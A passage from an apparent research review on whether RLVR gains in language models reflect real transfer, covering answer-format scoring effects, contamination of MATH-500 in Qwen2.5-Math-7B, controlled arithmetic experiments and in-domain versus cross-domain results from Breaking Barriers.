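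Lyu measured this effect on four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics and tested on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Where the public scoring programs showed a clear gain, the average gain was 22.5 points with those programs and 4.0 points with Lyu's. Format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. This share was 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, 77% when language models read a sample of the responses instead, and 75% when Lyu included every comparison with a non-zero reported gain.

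These percentages apply to scores that Lyu produced, partly by using the programs on benchmarks they weren't intended for, so they don't show how much of any published gain comes from format. The effect also depends on the model. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, format accounted for about 2% of the gain, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked to.

For new mathematics questions with free-form answers, the problem is smaller. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both base and trained models boxed at least 96% of the answers that Lyu's program could read, and programs that read only the box measured almost no gain in format. The large format effect in the one-question experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to what Shan Yang calls finishing than to moving an answer into a box, because the base model often failed to complete an answer at all.

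### Test questions in the pretraining data

Benchmark contamination means that a model has seen test questions before the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* checked for it by giving models the first 60% of each question and seeing whether they could write the rest word for word.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
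| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given only the first part of each question. On LiveMathBench, which was newer than the model, the figure was 2%. Much of MATH-500 was almost certainly in the model's pretraining data.

Contamination raises the base model's score as well as the trained model's, so it doesn't produce a gain by itself. But it can exaggerate a gain if the base model has memorised an answer that it only gives after training. The researchers found some evidence of this, since much of the model's apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought it up to the score the base model had reached without the chat template.

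For a clean test, the researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of any length. The base models' accuracy fell steadily as the expressions got longer, as expected if the models were calculating answers rather than remembering them. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such expressions with GRPO. With correct rewards, accuracy rose steadily past what they regarded as the base model's ceiling. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

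So RLVR did transfer to new questions that the model couldn't have memorised, but only with correct rewards. The researchers also conclude that random rewards work on MATH-500 because of contamination. That is less certain, because arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways, and later experiments found gains from random rewards on new problems too. For Qwen2.5 models, a gain on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 is weak evidence of transfer. Gains on later or newly generated questions are stronger evidence.

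### Inside and outside the training domain

Contamination and answer format can make transfer look broader than it is. A comparison across subjects gives some idea of its limits. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Hu, Zhu and colleagues compared 18 released models with their base models on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, and questions that need knowledge of fields such as law, medicine or finance. Pass@1 rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

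Results varied widely around the averages. The in-domain changes ranged from −26 to +30 points, and eight of the 18 models got worse in their own domain. The median changes were +1.7 points inside the training domain and −2.5 outside it. Some scores seem to reflect failures to extract the models' answers. One base model scored 3.26% on PubMedQA, far below what it would have scored by guessing among the three possible answers (yes, no and maybe). Models trained only on code gained 9.5 points on code but 15.4 on mathematics, which suggests that some of what they learned was general, such as completing their answers.

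Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training domain, so Hu and colleagues trained three models themselves. All three started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and used the same settings, and each was trained on 40,000 questions from one domain. The model trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points on mathematics benchmarks and lost 1.8 points on the others combined, improving on code but getting worse on knowledge questions. The model trained on code also got worse on knowledge questions.

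Part of the 3.1-point gain may again come from finishing more responses within the token limit. Responses were limited to about 8,000 tokens in the training runs and about 16,000 in the tests. In Chen Yang's tests at 16,000 tokens, the same base model still hit the limit on 15.5% of its responses.

Training on mathematics doesn't always lower scores in other domains either. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same mathematics questions, it gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 on the other domains, both statistically significant. The gap was about 5 points, almost the same as for the DeepSeek model. In a longer run on mathematics, the gap grew at first and then levelled off.

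The model trained on knowledge questions got worse on knowledge benchmarks but better at mathematics. Its training set and those benchmarks were both labelled "knowledge", but they covered different subjects and probably had few methods in common. If "the same kind" means the same task family, most of these test questions were of a different kind from the training questions.
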